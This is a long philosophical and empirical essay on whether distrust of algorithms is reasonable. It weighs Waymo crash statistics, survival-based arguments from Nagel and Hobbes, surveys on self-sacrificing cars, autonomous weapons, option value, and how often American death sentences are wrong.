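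Some experts can outperform an algorithm, but a person may not know whether theirs is one of them. In one study of bail decisions, an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, and the other 10% outperformed the algorithm. A defendant who knew he had one of the best judges would be right to prefer her. If he is assigned a judge at random and can't tell how good she is, the algorithm is probably more accurate than she is.

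Some of what looks like bias may also be self-interest. The app that advised drivers where to find passengers was designed to make the best use of all the drivers together rather than to maximise each driver's income, so some drivers may have earned more by ignoring it. A transplant patient could similarly worry that a program that saves the most patients overall might not make the best decision for them.

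Moral qualms are the hardest to classify. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that the feeling that a human should decide about bail or life-saving treatment might be a moral rule of thumb, generally useful but sometimes misleading, and that strong evidence of the algorithm's performance might overcome it. They also use Filiz and colleagues' term for the stronger resistance to algorithms in grave decisions, the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", but the term is apt only if accuracy is most of what matters in those decisions.

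The surveys may also overstate the damage. Sunstein and Gaffe cite early evidence that people use algorithms more consistently when they make real judgments than when they answer hypothetical questions. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders between February and early August 2026, when it admitted only people from a waiting list. These volunteers don't represent the city, but they did choose to ride in automated cars.

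### What the aversion could cost on the road

Woods supported his case with Tesla's early figures, which showed one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous software on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles for American cars in general. These figures are now out of date, and the comparison favored the software because drivers used it mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer, and a human was supervising it. Woods admits in a footnote that a fairer comparison would be with new cars of similar value.

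Much better evidence came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places and years. The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless-car companies must report even minor damage to the federal government, while the human records contain only crashes that police recorded. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that about 22% were serious enough for a police report, according to Carrier Management (2026). They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had usable mileage data.

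Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, so this result is based on two or three crashes.

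The count of 64 could be too low, because it depends on Waymo's own crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to crash reports from all driverless-car companies. Among crashes where the report form named a police agency, the model marked 47% as not worth reporting to police, nearly always because the written description didn't mention them. But even if the true count were double, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. The human count is also too low, since many drivers don't report their crashes.

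Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The rates are vehicles in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

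Waymo calculated the human rates from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injuries of any kind, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

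The harm from avoiding these cars is the difference in crash rates multiplied by the miles people would otherwise have travelled in them. If aversion kept 100 million miles of trips a year in human-driven cars, there would be about 310 more injury crashes a year based on Waymo's figures, some 20 of them causing serious injury or death. But nobody knows the real number of miles. People also avoid robotaxis because they are expensive or don't serve the area, and neither Woods nor Sunstein and Gaffe estimate how many trips aversion alone prevents. The calculation also assumes that an average human driver would replace the robotaxi, but some riders would have walked or taken a bus.

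Driving is also the setting most favorable to Woods's argument. A car that brakes late may kill someone, but in most crashes no machine has assessed a particular person and decided that he should die. People could therefore accept Waymo's safety record and still refuse to let a machine decide their criminal sentences.

### Who may reasonably doubt the record

Someone who has never seen these figures may be justified, given what she knows, in distrusting a driverless car. Woods grants that it can make sense to hold machines to a higher standard when we lack information about their performance. We still lack that information for most driverless-car companies because they don't publish their mileage, and a good record for Waymo is weak evidence about a competitor with different software.

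Even the evidence on Waymo has gaps. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 of them die on the roads, which is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only three or four deaths over all of Waymo's driverless miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it is indirect evidence.

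Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board, and that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone gets hurt. Having fewer people in crashes is a real benefit to the public, but not to a person deciding whether to get in. A better measure for her is how often the car's own airbags open, since that doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside. That rate is 95% lower for driverless cars than for human-driven ones.

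She might also want to know whether Waymo is safer than she is. The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober, attentive ones. A careful driver would therefore reduce her risk by less than 82%, though nobody can say how much less. The age of the cars made little difference in a study of insurance claims, where Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

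Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. If professional risk assessors want more data, an ordinary passenger who hesitates is hardly irrational. But such doubts should shrink as evidence accumulates, and someone whose distrust stays the same whatever the data show is no longer basing it on evidence.

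### Inequality, power and what counts as better

Woods admits that a machine with a better average record can still be the wrong choice. He thinks we might reasonably reject self-driving cars if they reduced deaths overall but increased them for one group. Waymo's figures are reassuring about people outside the car, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but they don't compare rich and poor neighbourhoods or racial groups.

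He also thinks it reasonable to resist an algorithm that improves people's lives if it makes them dependent on a powerful company. A city that replaced its human drivers with one company's self-driving cars would have little leverage over that company. But this is an objection to monopoly and would apply equally to a company that employed every human driver in the city. Finally, he concedes that people sometimes trust machines too much, so the remedy for robophobia can't be to favour machines in general.

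These concessions still concern who gets hurt and who ends up with power, which are outcomes. Woods acknowledges that "better" can mean several things, and notes that a perfectly safe car would be useless if it only went five miles an hour. But he explicitly rejects the idea that people can be entitled to have a human do certain tasks regardless of results. Defenders of the aversion dispute that rejection, and he gives little argument for it.

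Suppose human judges condemn five of every hundred innocent defendants to death and a machine condemns three. A defender of the human court has to accept the two additional wrongful deaths, and Woods would ask what could be worth that. The defender can reply that we already accept deaths for the sake of how the state treats people. Police who searched every home without a warrant would probably prevent some murders, and most of us still want them to get a warrant. That reply shows that people care about more than outcomes, but not that having a human judge is as important as being safe from arbitrary searches, or important enough to justify the two additional deaths.

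## Survival: when the wish to stay alive counts against the machine

Two additional wrongful deaths are a lot to accept in exchange for a human hearing. A simpler defence of the aversion is that people want to stay alive and think a human is less likely to kill them. This defence assumes that death is bad for the person who dies, which the Greek philosopher Epicurus denied.

### Why dying is a loss

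Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and bad require awareness, and that death ends all awareness. Death does not come until we no longer exist, so there is never anyone for it to harm. He thought it foolish to dread something that will cause no distress when it comes. If he was right, a prisoner could still object to a painful execution, but the prisoner would lose nothing by dying and would have no reason to prefer the decider that makes fewer fatal mistakes. Woods's argument would also fail, because the people who die when others avoid machines would be no worse off for dying.

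The philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees in *Death* (1970) that being dead is not unpleasant. He thinks death is bad because of what it takes away, and that people can suffer a misfortune without noticing it. His example is an intelligent adult with a brain injury that reduces him to the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would think something terrible has happened to him, because they compare his life now with the life he would have had. Nagel argues that someone who dies has likewise lost the life he would have gone on to live, even though we can't name a time at which he suffers the loss.

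Nagel also answers the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that since nobody minds not having existed before birth, it makes no sense to fear not existing after death. A man who dies at thirty could have lived longer, so death deprives him of those years. But anyone born a century earlier would have been someone else, so he lost nothing by not being born sooner.

If Nagel is right, how much a person loses by dying depends on the life she would otherwise have had. A patient who would have lived another forty years loses those years whether a surgeon or a program makes the fatal mistake. On Nagel's account, she has a strong reason to care about her chance of dying but no reason to care who decides.

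### What nobody can agree to

Thomas Hobbes thought that the wish to survive limits what anyone can consent to. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people give up a right only in exchange for some good to themselves. Nobody could gain by giving up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him, so nothing he says can count as giving it up. He can agree that others may kill him if he breaks his word, but he can't bind himself not to resist them. Hobbes thinks everyone accepts this in practice, since states use armed guards to take criminals to their execution even though the criminals consented to the law that condemned them. In a later chapter, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he adds that a justly condemned man may refuse an order to kill himself, or to go without food or medicine.

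The legal scholar Alice Ristroph (2009) explains in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory* that under this right the prisoner does no wrong by resisting, but the state has no duty to let him succeed. In Hobbes's terms, the detective in *Mercy* would be blameless if he broke out of the chair or sabotaged the judge, and the court would be within its rights to strap him in.

People could therefore consent to an automated court, in the sense of authorising it to condemn them, without promising to submit to its sentence. The same is true of a human court, so Hobbes's argument gives no reason to prefer a human one. Nobody would need to make a covenant with a machine judge, because the covenant that creates a state is between its subjects, and the judge would be an instrument of the state they had authorised. Hobbes says that we can't make covenants with animals because they don't understand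 our speech, but this wouldn't rule out a machine judge even if it applied to machines.

Hobbes's reasoning may even count in the machine's favour. He thinks a condemned man resists because he naturally chooses the lesser evil, which is to risk death by fighting rather than face certain death by submitting. Someone who used this principle to choose between a human and a machine would pick whichever was less likely to kill her.

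### When the machine is less likely to kill

The main difficulty for the survival defence is that if a machine lowers a person's chance of dying, her wish to stay alive is a reason to choose it. The participants who chose a doctor over a machine that failed a fifth as often can't justify that choice by their wish to survive, unless they disbelieved the figures.

Sometimes a machine lowers everyone's risk because it will do something that a human should refuse to do. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, imagine three unconscious patients attached to a medical robot. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has B and Annabelle has AB. All three have a disease that will soon reach one of three equally likely stages, the same one for all of them. Each stage is harmless to a different blood type and kills patients with the other two. If the patients receive a drug, the stage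 instead kills the patient it would have spared and spares the other two. The robot must give the drug to all three patients or to none.

| Stage reached | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Suppose a doctor waits until she knows that the disease has reached stage A. If she then gives the drug, she knowingly kills Ali, who was in no danger, to save two others. Most people would recoil from that. But if she had to decide without knowing the stage, the drug would cut each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and Francis and Karhu think it would be permissible to give it. Someone who programs the robot before the disease progresses doesn't know the stage either, so they conclude that programming it to give the drug is also permissible, even though everyone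 will know who is going to die when the robot gives it.

They support this by imagining three separate drugs, each affecting only one patient. Giving Ali his drug would be like operating on an unconscious man whose cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him, when the surgery has a 1/3 chance of killing him. A surgeon should operate, and the case for treating Ali doesn't change if Bianca and Annabelle get their drugs too. Giving all three drugs, in turn, has exactly the same effect as giving the shared one.

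Francis and Karhu think using a machine matters because it changes when a human acts. A doctor who gives the drug after learning the stage has to justify killing Ali at that moment. When a robot gives it, it may be that no human is acting, and the robot is not a moral agent whose conduct needs justifying. Only the programming needs a justification, and the programmer can truthfully tell each patient that it improved their chances.

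The philosopher Johann Frick disagrees, holding that every stage of a procedure, including any that a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person at the time. Otherwise, it would be acceptable for a doctor to start an automatic process that picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Each child might be better off taking the gamble, but starting the process is still appalling. Francis and Karhu reply that if this is wrong, it is because of what it does to the children's bodies. They think it would be just as wrong to press a button that killed ten children at random, even if the experiments came afterwards and nobody objected to them. That is a good answer to Frick's explanation, but the example still suggests that lowering everyone's risk is not always enough to make a rule acceptable,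 and Francis and Karhu claim only that it provides some justification.

The conclusion also depends on nobody interfering later. If doctors could stop the robot once they knew the stage, and always did so to protect the healthy patient, nobody would get the drug and each patient's risk would return to 2/3. In this unusual case, a chance to appeal would double everyone's risk of dying. A human who was certain to follow the rule would protect the patients just as well as the robot, so patients who want to survive have reason to prefer a decider that will follow the rule, whether human or machine.

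### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Car buyers know more about their position than these patients do, and that knowledge affects what they want. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save a larger number of pedestrians, and 50 for one that would always protect its passengers.

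The same concern for survival can explain why people favour a rule that minimises deaths but prefer to buy a car that protects its passengers. Suppose every unavoidable crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and that everyone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. A rule that protects passengers then gives each person a 10/11 chance of dying in such a crash, while a rule that minimises deaths gives each a 1/11 chance. Anyone who didn't know whether she would be the passenger or a pedestrian would choose the second rule. But a buyer knows that she will always be a passenger in her own car, and that her safety as a pedestrian depends on which cars other people buy. Whatever they buy, she is safer in a car that protects her. If everyone buys such a car for this reason, everyone faces a higher risk than if all cars minimised deaths.

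A law could require all driverless cars to minimise deaths, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that this might put people off buying them. Among 393 people in their last survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The resulting delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

These buyers were choosing between machines, so their reluctance is not evidence of an aversion to machines in general. Participants in another of the surveys thought self-sacrifice was about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm chose it. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, though on average they opposed both.

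A person who drives herself because a driverless car might sacrifice her may also be wrong about which choice is more likely to keep her alive. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If deaths also fell by 90%, her own driving would be as safe only if driverless cars deliberately sacrificed nine passengers for every one who died in an ordinary driverless crash.

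Later surveys only partly confirm the original pattern. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a driverless car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose. But the Japanese participants preferred cars that save pedestrians, so putting oneself first is not universal. According to Takaguchi and colleagues, Liu and Liu studied 580 people in China and found that they would pay more for a car that protects its occupants.

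Sui's *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, another Chinese survey, complicates this. Of its 460 respondents, 56% would design a car that sacrifices the few to save the many, but only 44% would buy one. More than half were also reluctant to buy a "selfish" car, which always puts its owner first. Yet 77% would buy a hybrid, which puts the owner before pedestrians but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger. The hybrid protects its owner just as well as the selfish car, so concern for survival can't explain why it was so much more popular. People may have disliked the idea of pedestrians dying needlessly, or the blunter description of the selfish car. All these surveys asked about imaginary purchases, and people may choose differently when paying for a real car.

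### When the machine may have a hidden fault

The wish to survive can favour the human even when the machine is probably safer. Suppose a patient's risk of dying is 1 in 1,000 if a human decides. If the machine works as intended, her risk is 0.5 in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would raise her risk to 10 in 1,000. Her overall risk with the machine is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 in 1,000.

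She should choose the human, even though there is a 90% chance that the machine would halve her risk. To find the point at which she should be indifferent, let *p* be the chance of a fault and set the two risks equal:

0.5(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 1, so *p* = 0.5 / 9.5, or about 5.3%.

If the chance of a fault is higher than this threshold, the human is safer for her. The machine will probably do better, but that isn't a good enough reason for her to choose it.

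This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a fault and give it a 10% chance. She needs some evidence for her figure, such as a poor record for similar machines or a lack of testing. Humans can have hidden faults too, and her surgeon may be drunk or incompetent. But if the 1 in 1,000 comes from the long record of many surgeons, it already accounts for the bad ones.

Every copy of a program can have the same fault, which matters more to a population than to one person. Suppose the chance of a fault is only 3%. The patient's risk with the machine is 0.785 in 1,000, so she should choose it, and it makes no difference to her whether other patients' machines would fail too. Across a million patients, human deciders would cause about 1,000 deaths. Machines with independent faults would almost certainly cause close to 785. If all the machines shared one program, they would have a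 97% chance of causing about 500 deaths and a 3% chance of causing about 10,000. The average is still 785, but a health minister responsible for all these patients might reasonably reject the gamble if a disaster on that scale would overwhelm the hospitals.

She could also introduce the machine gradually. At 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, a fault would become obvious long before the machine had treated a million people, and engineers could correct every copy at once.

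Testing reduces the patient's doubt as well. Suppose she starts with her original 10% chance of a fault, and the machine handles 73 test cases without a death. A faulty machine would do this about 48% of the time and a sound one about 96% of the time, so the chance of a fault falls to 5.2%, just below the break-even point. After 300 cases without a death, it is about 0.6%. These figures assume that the fault would show up in the tests. A fault that affects only patients with a rare condition could go undetected in thousands of tests on other people, so a patient with that condition would still have reason to worry.

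Patients can't test a drug's safety themselves. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) compares autonomous weapons with the malaria drug Mefloquine. If one patient hallucinates after taking it, that doesn't show whether the drug is acceptably safe, because that depends on how many others took it and what happened to them. Simpson and Müller therefore think governments have a duty to test autonomous weapons and license each type before anyone uses it.

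### Who carries the risk in war

A civilian in a war zone doesn't choose the weapons used around her, so the question for her is whether others may impose their risk on her. Simpson and Müller consider an army that replaces its soldiers with robots. The soldiers are now safe, while civilians on the other side may die when a robot mistakes them for fighters. This looks like an unfair transfer of risk. To decide whether it is one, Simpson and Müller compare several ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people, starting with two from the philosopher James Lenman:

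| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Help most people but endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

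Endangering a million people is objectionable, even though it leads to fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, because those people face five times their original risk for the sake of others. Helping some people more than others is much easier to defend, since nobody is worse off. Equal help would be fairer still, but Simpson and Müller think it isn't possible in war, because robots remove the soldiers' risk completely and can't do the same for civilians.

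They conclude that robots can be fair to civilians if the civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows. They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

The comparison depends on its baseline. If robots halved a civilian's risk in each war but made wars three times as likely, her total risk would be 50% higher. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make governments too willing to fight, and they don't claim to have shown that using them is right all things considered. Robots might also protect civilians on average but endanger farmers by mistaking their tools for rifles, and the farmers could object under Simpson and Müller's own principle.

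Simpson and Müller accept that being hunted by a robot may hold a special horror, and that many people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a robot. They compare this to paying more for a product just to avoid paying tax. They expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. That prediction doesn't settle whether people are mistaken to feel the horror now. But anyone who would accept a greater chance of dying to avoid the robot must have some reason other than survival.

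## Finality: why errors that cannot be undone call for more caution

Many people think an irreversible decision should come later and go through more checks than other decisions. This could be a good reason to reject a fast machine whose decisions can't be appealed, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human judge.

### What waiting is worth

Economists developed a version of this argument for land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry introduced the idea of option value (or "quasi-option value"). The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

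Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple model. A landowner can develop a valley now or leave it wild for a year and then decide. Development is permanent, and in a year she will know what the valley is worth in each state. Let *D* be its value from next year on if she develops it, *W* its value if she leaves it wild, and E an average over everything she might learn. The option value is

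E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*]).

This is what she gets on average by choosing after she knows the values, minus what she gets by choosing now. It is never negative, because knowing more can't make her choose worse on average. If she would otherwise develop the valley now, the value of waiting comes to

*p* × *L* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of learning that development would be a mistake, *L* is the loss she then avoids, and *c* is the cost of a year's delay.

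Suppose a planner could build a dam worth $20 million in a wild valley that, left alone, is equally likely to be worth $30 million or nothing. The wild valley is worth $15 million on average, so the dam looks better. But if she waits a year to learn the valley's value, she can keep it if it is worth $30 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing, which gives her $25 million on average. The option value of waiting is $5 million, because it gives her a 50% chance of avoiding a $10 million loss. She should wait if a year without the dam costs her less than that.

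This calculation doesn't assume that she dislikes risk, so caution about irreversible decisions need not be a sign of timidity. But Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If a prisoner spends ten years on death row and nobody looks at his case, he lives ten years longer, but the delay doesn't improve the decision.

Fisher derives the option value by maximising expected benefits over both years, and a machine that did the same would wait whenever waiting was worthwhile. This suggests that *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, is wrong to argue that irreversible actions create a contradiction for AI systems that maximise expected utility. Irreversible decisions go wrong when the decision-maker replaces an uncertain future with its average and decides at once, a mistake Fisher admits generations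 of cost-benefit analysts have made, himself included.

The same reasoning applies to executions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 condemned prisoners are innocent, and another year of investigation would clear two of them. Delaying every execution by a year then saves two innocent people but keeps the others in prison for longer. Most people would accept that. But they would face a similar choice every year after that, for as long as investigators might still find something. Unless delay has some serious drawback, the state should keep postponing the executions each time.

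### How an appeal can matter more than accuracy

Suppose human judges issue 1,000 death orders and 2% of them are wrong. If appeals catch 60% of the errors, they save 12 of the 20 innocent people and the other 8 die. If a machine issues the 1,000 orders instead, with an error rate of 1% but no appeals, 10 innocent people die, which is more than under the judges even though the machine makes half as many errors.

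| Wrongful deaths per 1,000 orders | No appeal | Appeal catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human, wrong in 2% of cases | 20 | 8 |
| Machine, wrong in 1% of cases | 10 | 4 |

Write *e*_H and *e*_M for the error rates of the human and the machine, and *a* for the share of the human's errors that appeals catch. The machine without an appeal does better than the human with one if

*e*_M < *e*_H(1 − *a*).

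Here the right-hand side is 2% × 0.4, so the machine's error rate would have to be below 0.8%. With the original error rates, the machine would do better only if appeals caught fewer than half of the human's errors.

This argument supports appeals, not human judges. The fewest innocent people die when a machine decides and its decisions can be appealed, so someone who prefers a human judge can't give finality as her reason. She may value an appeal whether or not it catches errors, but then her reason is that she wants a say in the decision.

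But the machine's errors could be harder to catch. If appeals caught only 20% of them, 8 people would die, as many as under the human judges. The catch rate might be that low if the reviewing judges deferred to the machine's score. If the appeals went to another copy of the same program with the same evidence, it would probably repeat every error.

The 60% figure is invented, and a real appeal may do much less than the name suggests. According to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, American appeals generally deal only with procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone. Exonerations usually come later, when compelling new evidence emerges. A condemned person may therefore benefit more from the years an appeal takes than from the hearing.

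Error rates of 1% or 2% are also low compared with what some standards of proof allow. Under the 92% threshold in *Mercy*, up to 80 of every 1,000 people executed could be innocent. Human courts don't clearly demand more certainty. Benjamin Yost (2023), a philosopher who opposes the death penalty, notes in *The Impermissibility of Execution* that American courts have never put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", though scholars usually suggest 90% or 95%.

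### How often death sentences are wrong

American law treats death as a special case among punishments, a doctrine lawyers call "death is different". In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. The plurality reasoned that death, because it is final, differs in kind from any prison term, so courts need greater reliability when deciding that it is the right punishment in a particular case.

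The extra scrutiny also makes it possible to estimate how often courts sentence innocent people to death. For most crimes, nobody can estimate the rate of false convictions, because few convictions are re-examined. But Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) argue in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that lawyers and judges search so hard for errors in death row cases that they probably find a large share of them.

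American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began before that period ended. That percentage understates the error rate because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row, and many others had left it after a court reduced their sentence to life in prison, at which point people largely stopped looking for errors. Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They estimated that if everyone had stayed under threat of execution, at least 4.1% would have been exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

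The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. That is doubtful, since courts try to avoid executing people whose guilt is in question. Gross and colleagues therefore tried assuming that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated and that those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate. Under these assumptions, the estimate was 4.4%. If instead a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

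If the 4.1% rate applied to the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the time of the study, more than 50 of them would have been innocent. Gross and colleagues believe the true number is lower, because courts tend to spare people whose guilt is in doubt, but they think it almost certain that several were innocent. If they are right, the checks save many innocent people from execution but miss some.

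Finding these errors took a long time. Exonerations from death row came 10.1 years after conviction on average, and one took 33 years. The delay is similar for other crimes. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that 3,797 people exonerated in the United States since 1989 had spent an average of 9.35 years in prison. A machine judge might search every existing record in minutes, but it couldn't make a lying witness confess ten years sooner. No judge, human or machine, could have used DNA fingerprinting before 1984, because it didn't exist. So a court that decides quickly and carries out the sentence at once gives up most of what it could have learned by waiting.

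Time also did much less to expose errors when nobody was looking for them. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who still were. Gross and colleagues conclude that most innocent people whose death sentences became life sentences will probably never clear their names. A right to reopen a machine's decision would similarly do little for a defendant with no lawyer or investigator to use it.

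The public also seems to care about error rates. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a Japanese study, cites research by Wu in which learning the rate of false convictions affected people's views of the death penalty, with a tipping point between 1% and 4.1%. If people believed a machine was wrong in only 1% of cases, they might tolerate executions they would oppose under human judges.

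### Whether execution is uniquely irrevocable

Justice William Brennan wrote in 1972 that "the finality of death precludes relief", and most people would find this obvious. In *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*, however, the philosopher Michael Davis (1984) points out that nobody can undo a prison sentence either, because nobody can give a prisoner back the life he would have had. If "revocable" means that the state can restore everything as it was, hardly any serious punishment is revocable.

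Davis prefers a weaker sense, in which the state revokes a punishment by compensating the person for it. The compensation must be substantial, and it must be either all the state can manage or enough for the person to say it made the punishment worth it. He argues that the state can compensate even the dead, because some of a person's interests continue after death.

*The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (Yost, 2011) uses an example to make it more plausible that a person can be compensated after death. A father with an incurable disease works two factory jobs so that his daughter can afford college. The state executes him for a murder he didn't commit, then clears his name and pays his daughter a million dollars. Since he cared more about her future than about his own last years, he might have accepted that exchange. If Nagel is right that people can suffer misfortunes they never notice,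 perhaps they can also benefit without noticing.

Yost still thinks execution is irrevocable, because compensation is only part of revoking a punishment. A state that paid a wrongly convicted man generously but kept him in his cell would not have revoked his punishment. It must also give him back control over his life, which it can't do if he is dead. Yost accepts that a few other punishments are also irrevocable by this standard, such as prolonged isolation and torture when they destroy a person's mind.

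This is a good reply to Davis, but it doesn't separate execution from life imprisonment as clearly as it seems to. An innocent man who dies in prison after thirty years can't regain control of his life either. The difference is that the state had thirty years to free him. Davis himself thinks the main difference between the two penalties is how long people have to discover an error and cancel the sentence. He would therefore restate the argument to say that, other things being equal, fallible beings should not use a penalty that makes errors less likely to be corrected. That makes finality a matter of degree, and the restated argument is enough to condemn a court that tries and executes people in a single morning.

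Yost's later work defends a stronger conclusion, that no court should ever sentence anyone to death. In any trial, a detective may have coerced a confession or a technician may have tampered with the samples. Many trials are free of such faults, but nobody can reliably tell which ones at the time. When a court is unsure how severe a punishment someone deserves, Yost argues, it should risk punishing them too little rather than too much. Courts may still send people to prison, because the state can release and compensate someone it wrongly imprisoned, but it can't do that for someone it has executed.

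Yost means this to hold even for legal systems that are as fair and rigorous as anyone can expect. It would therefore rule out every human judge, as well as a machine judge with an error rate of 0.1%. One objection is that a small enough risk might be worth taking if executions saved many lives. Yost replies that nobody has shown that they do, citing a National Research Council review which found that decades of research don't establish whether the death penalty raises, lowers or doesn't affect murder rates. His reply works for punishment, but the argument doesn't apply as easily to surgery, where a wrong decision is just as final but the benefits are clear.

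### Machines that carry out executions

Automation could also weaken some of the other arguments against the death penalty. *Execution by Lethal Autonomous Mechanism* (Abumusab, Sirbu and Floridi, 2025) identifies two objections that supporters of the death penalty might answer by having machines carry out executions: that executions harm the prison staff who perform them, and that current methods involve medicine in killing.

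They argue that machines would only move these problems elsewhere. The psychological and moral burden would pass from prison staff to the engineers who built the machine, and ethical scrutiny would shift from the medical sector to technology companies. They also think removing people from the execution would deprive the prisoner of a last conversation and comfort in his final moments, which a machine can't replace.

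The claim about the burden is open to doubt, since a programmer in another city may suffer far less than a guard who straps the prisoner down. A chaplain could comfort the prisoner whatever device killed him. Neither objection concerns finality, and if a human court passed the sentence, the machine would not be deciding who dies. But automating the last step could still affect finality, because prison staff can stop an execution if the governor telephones at the last minute, and a machine would need an equally dependable way of being stopped.

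A preprint by Zafar proposes a more general rule, that AI systems should never have final authority over decisions that can cause irreversible harm, including death, permanent disability and indefinite loss of liberty. Zafar's reason is that a machine can't bear responsibility, face sanctions or help repair a moral wrong. On this view, finality would be a reason to object to machines themselves. But a human judge can't apologise to someone who has been wrongly executed either, and the officials who chose to use a machine could apologise to the family and compensate them as well as a judge could. If the aim is to have somebody answerable, the state could make those officials answerable without having them decide each case.

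### When waiting also kills

The argument for delay assumes that one of the options keeps the decision open. The landowner can leave her valley alone and build next year, and a state can keep a prisoner alive. *Metis AI*, drawing on the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, says that option value applies only if the decision maker can choose when to act. In an emergency, the decision maker may not have that choice.

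*Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it rational to give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. That advice doesn't help a hospital decide which of two patients gets its last ventilator when each will die within the hour without it. Whichever patient the hospital refuses will die, and if it spends an hour hearing an appeal, both will.

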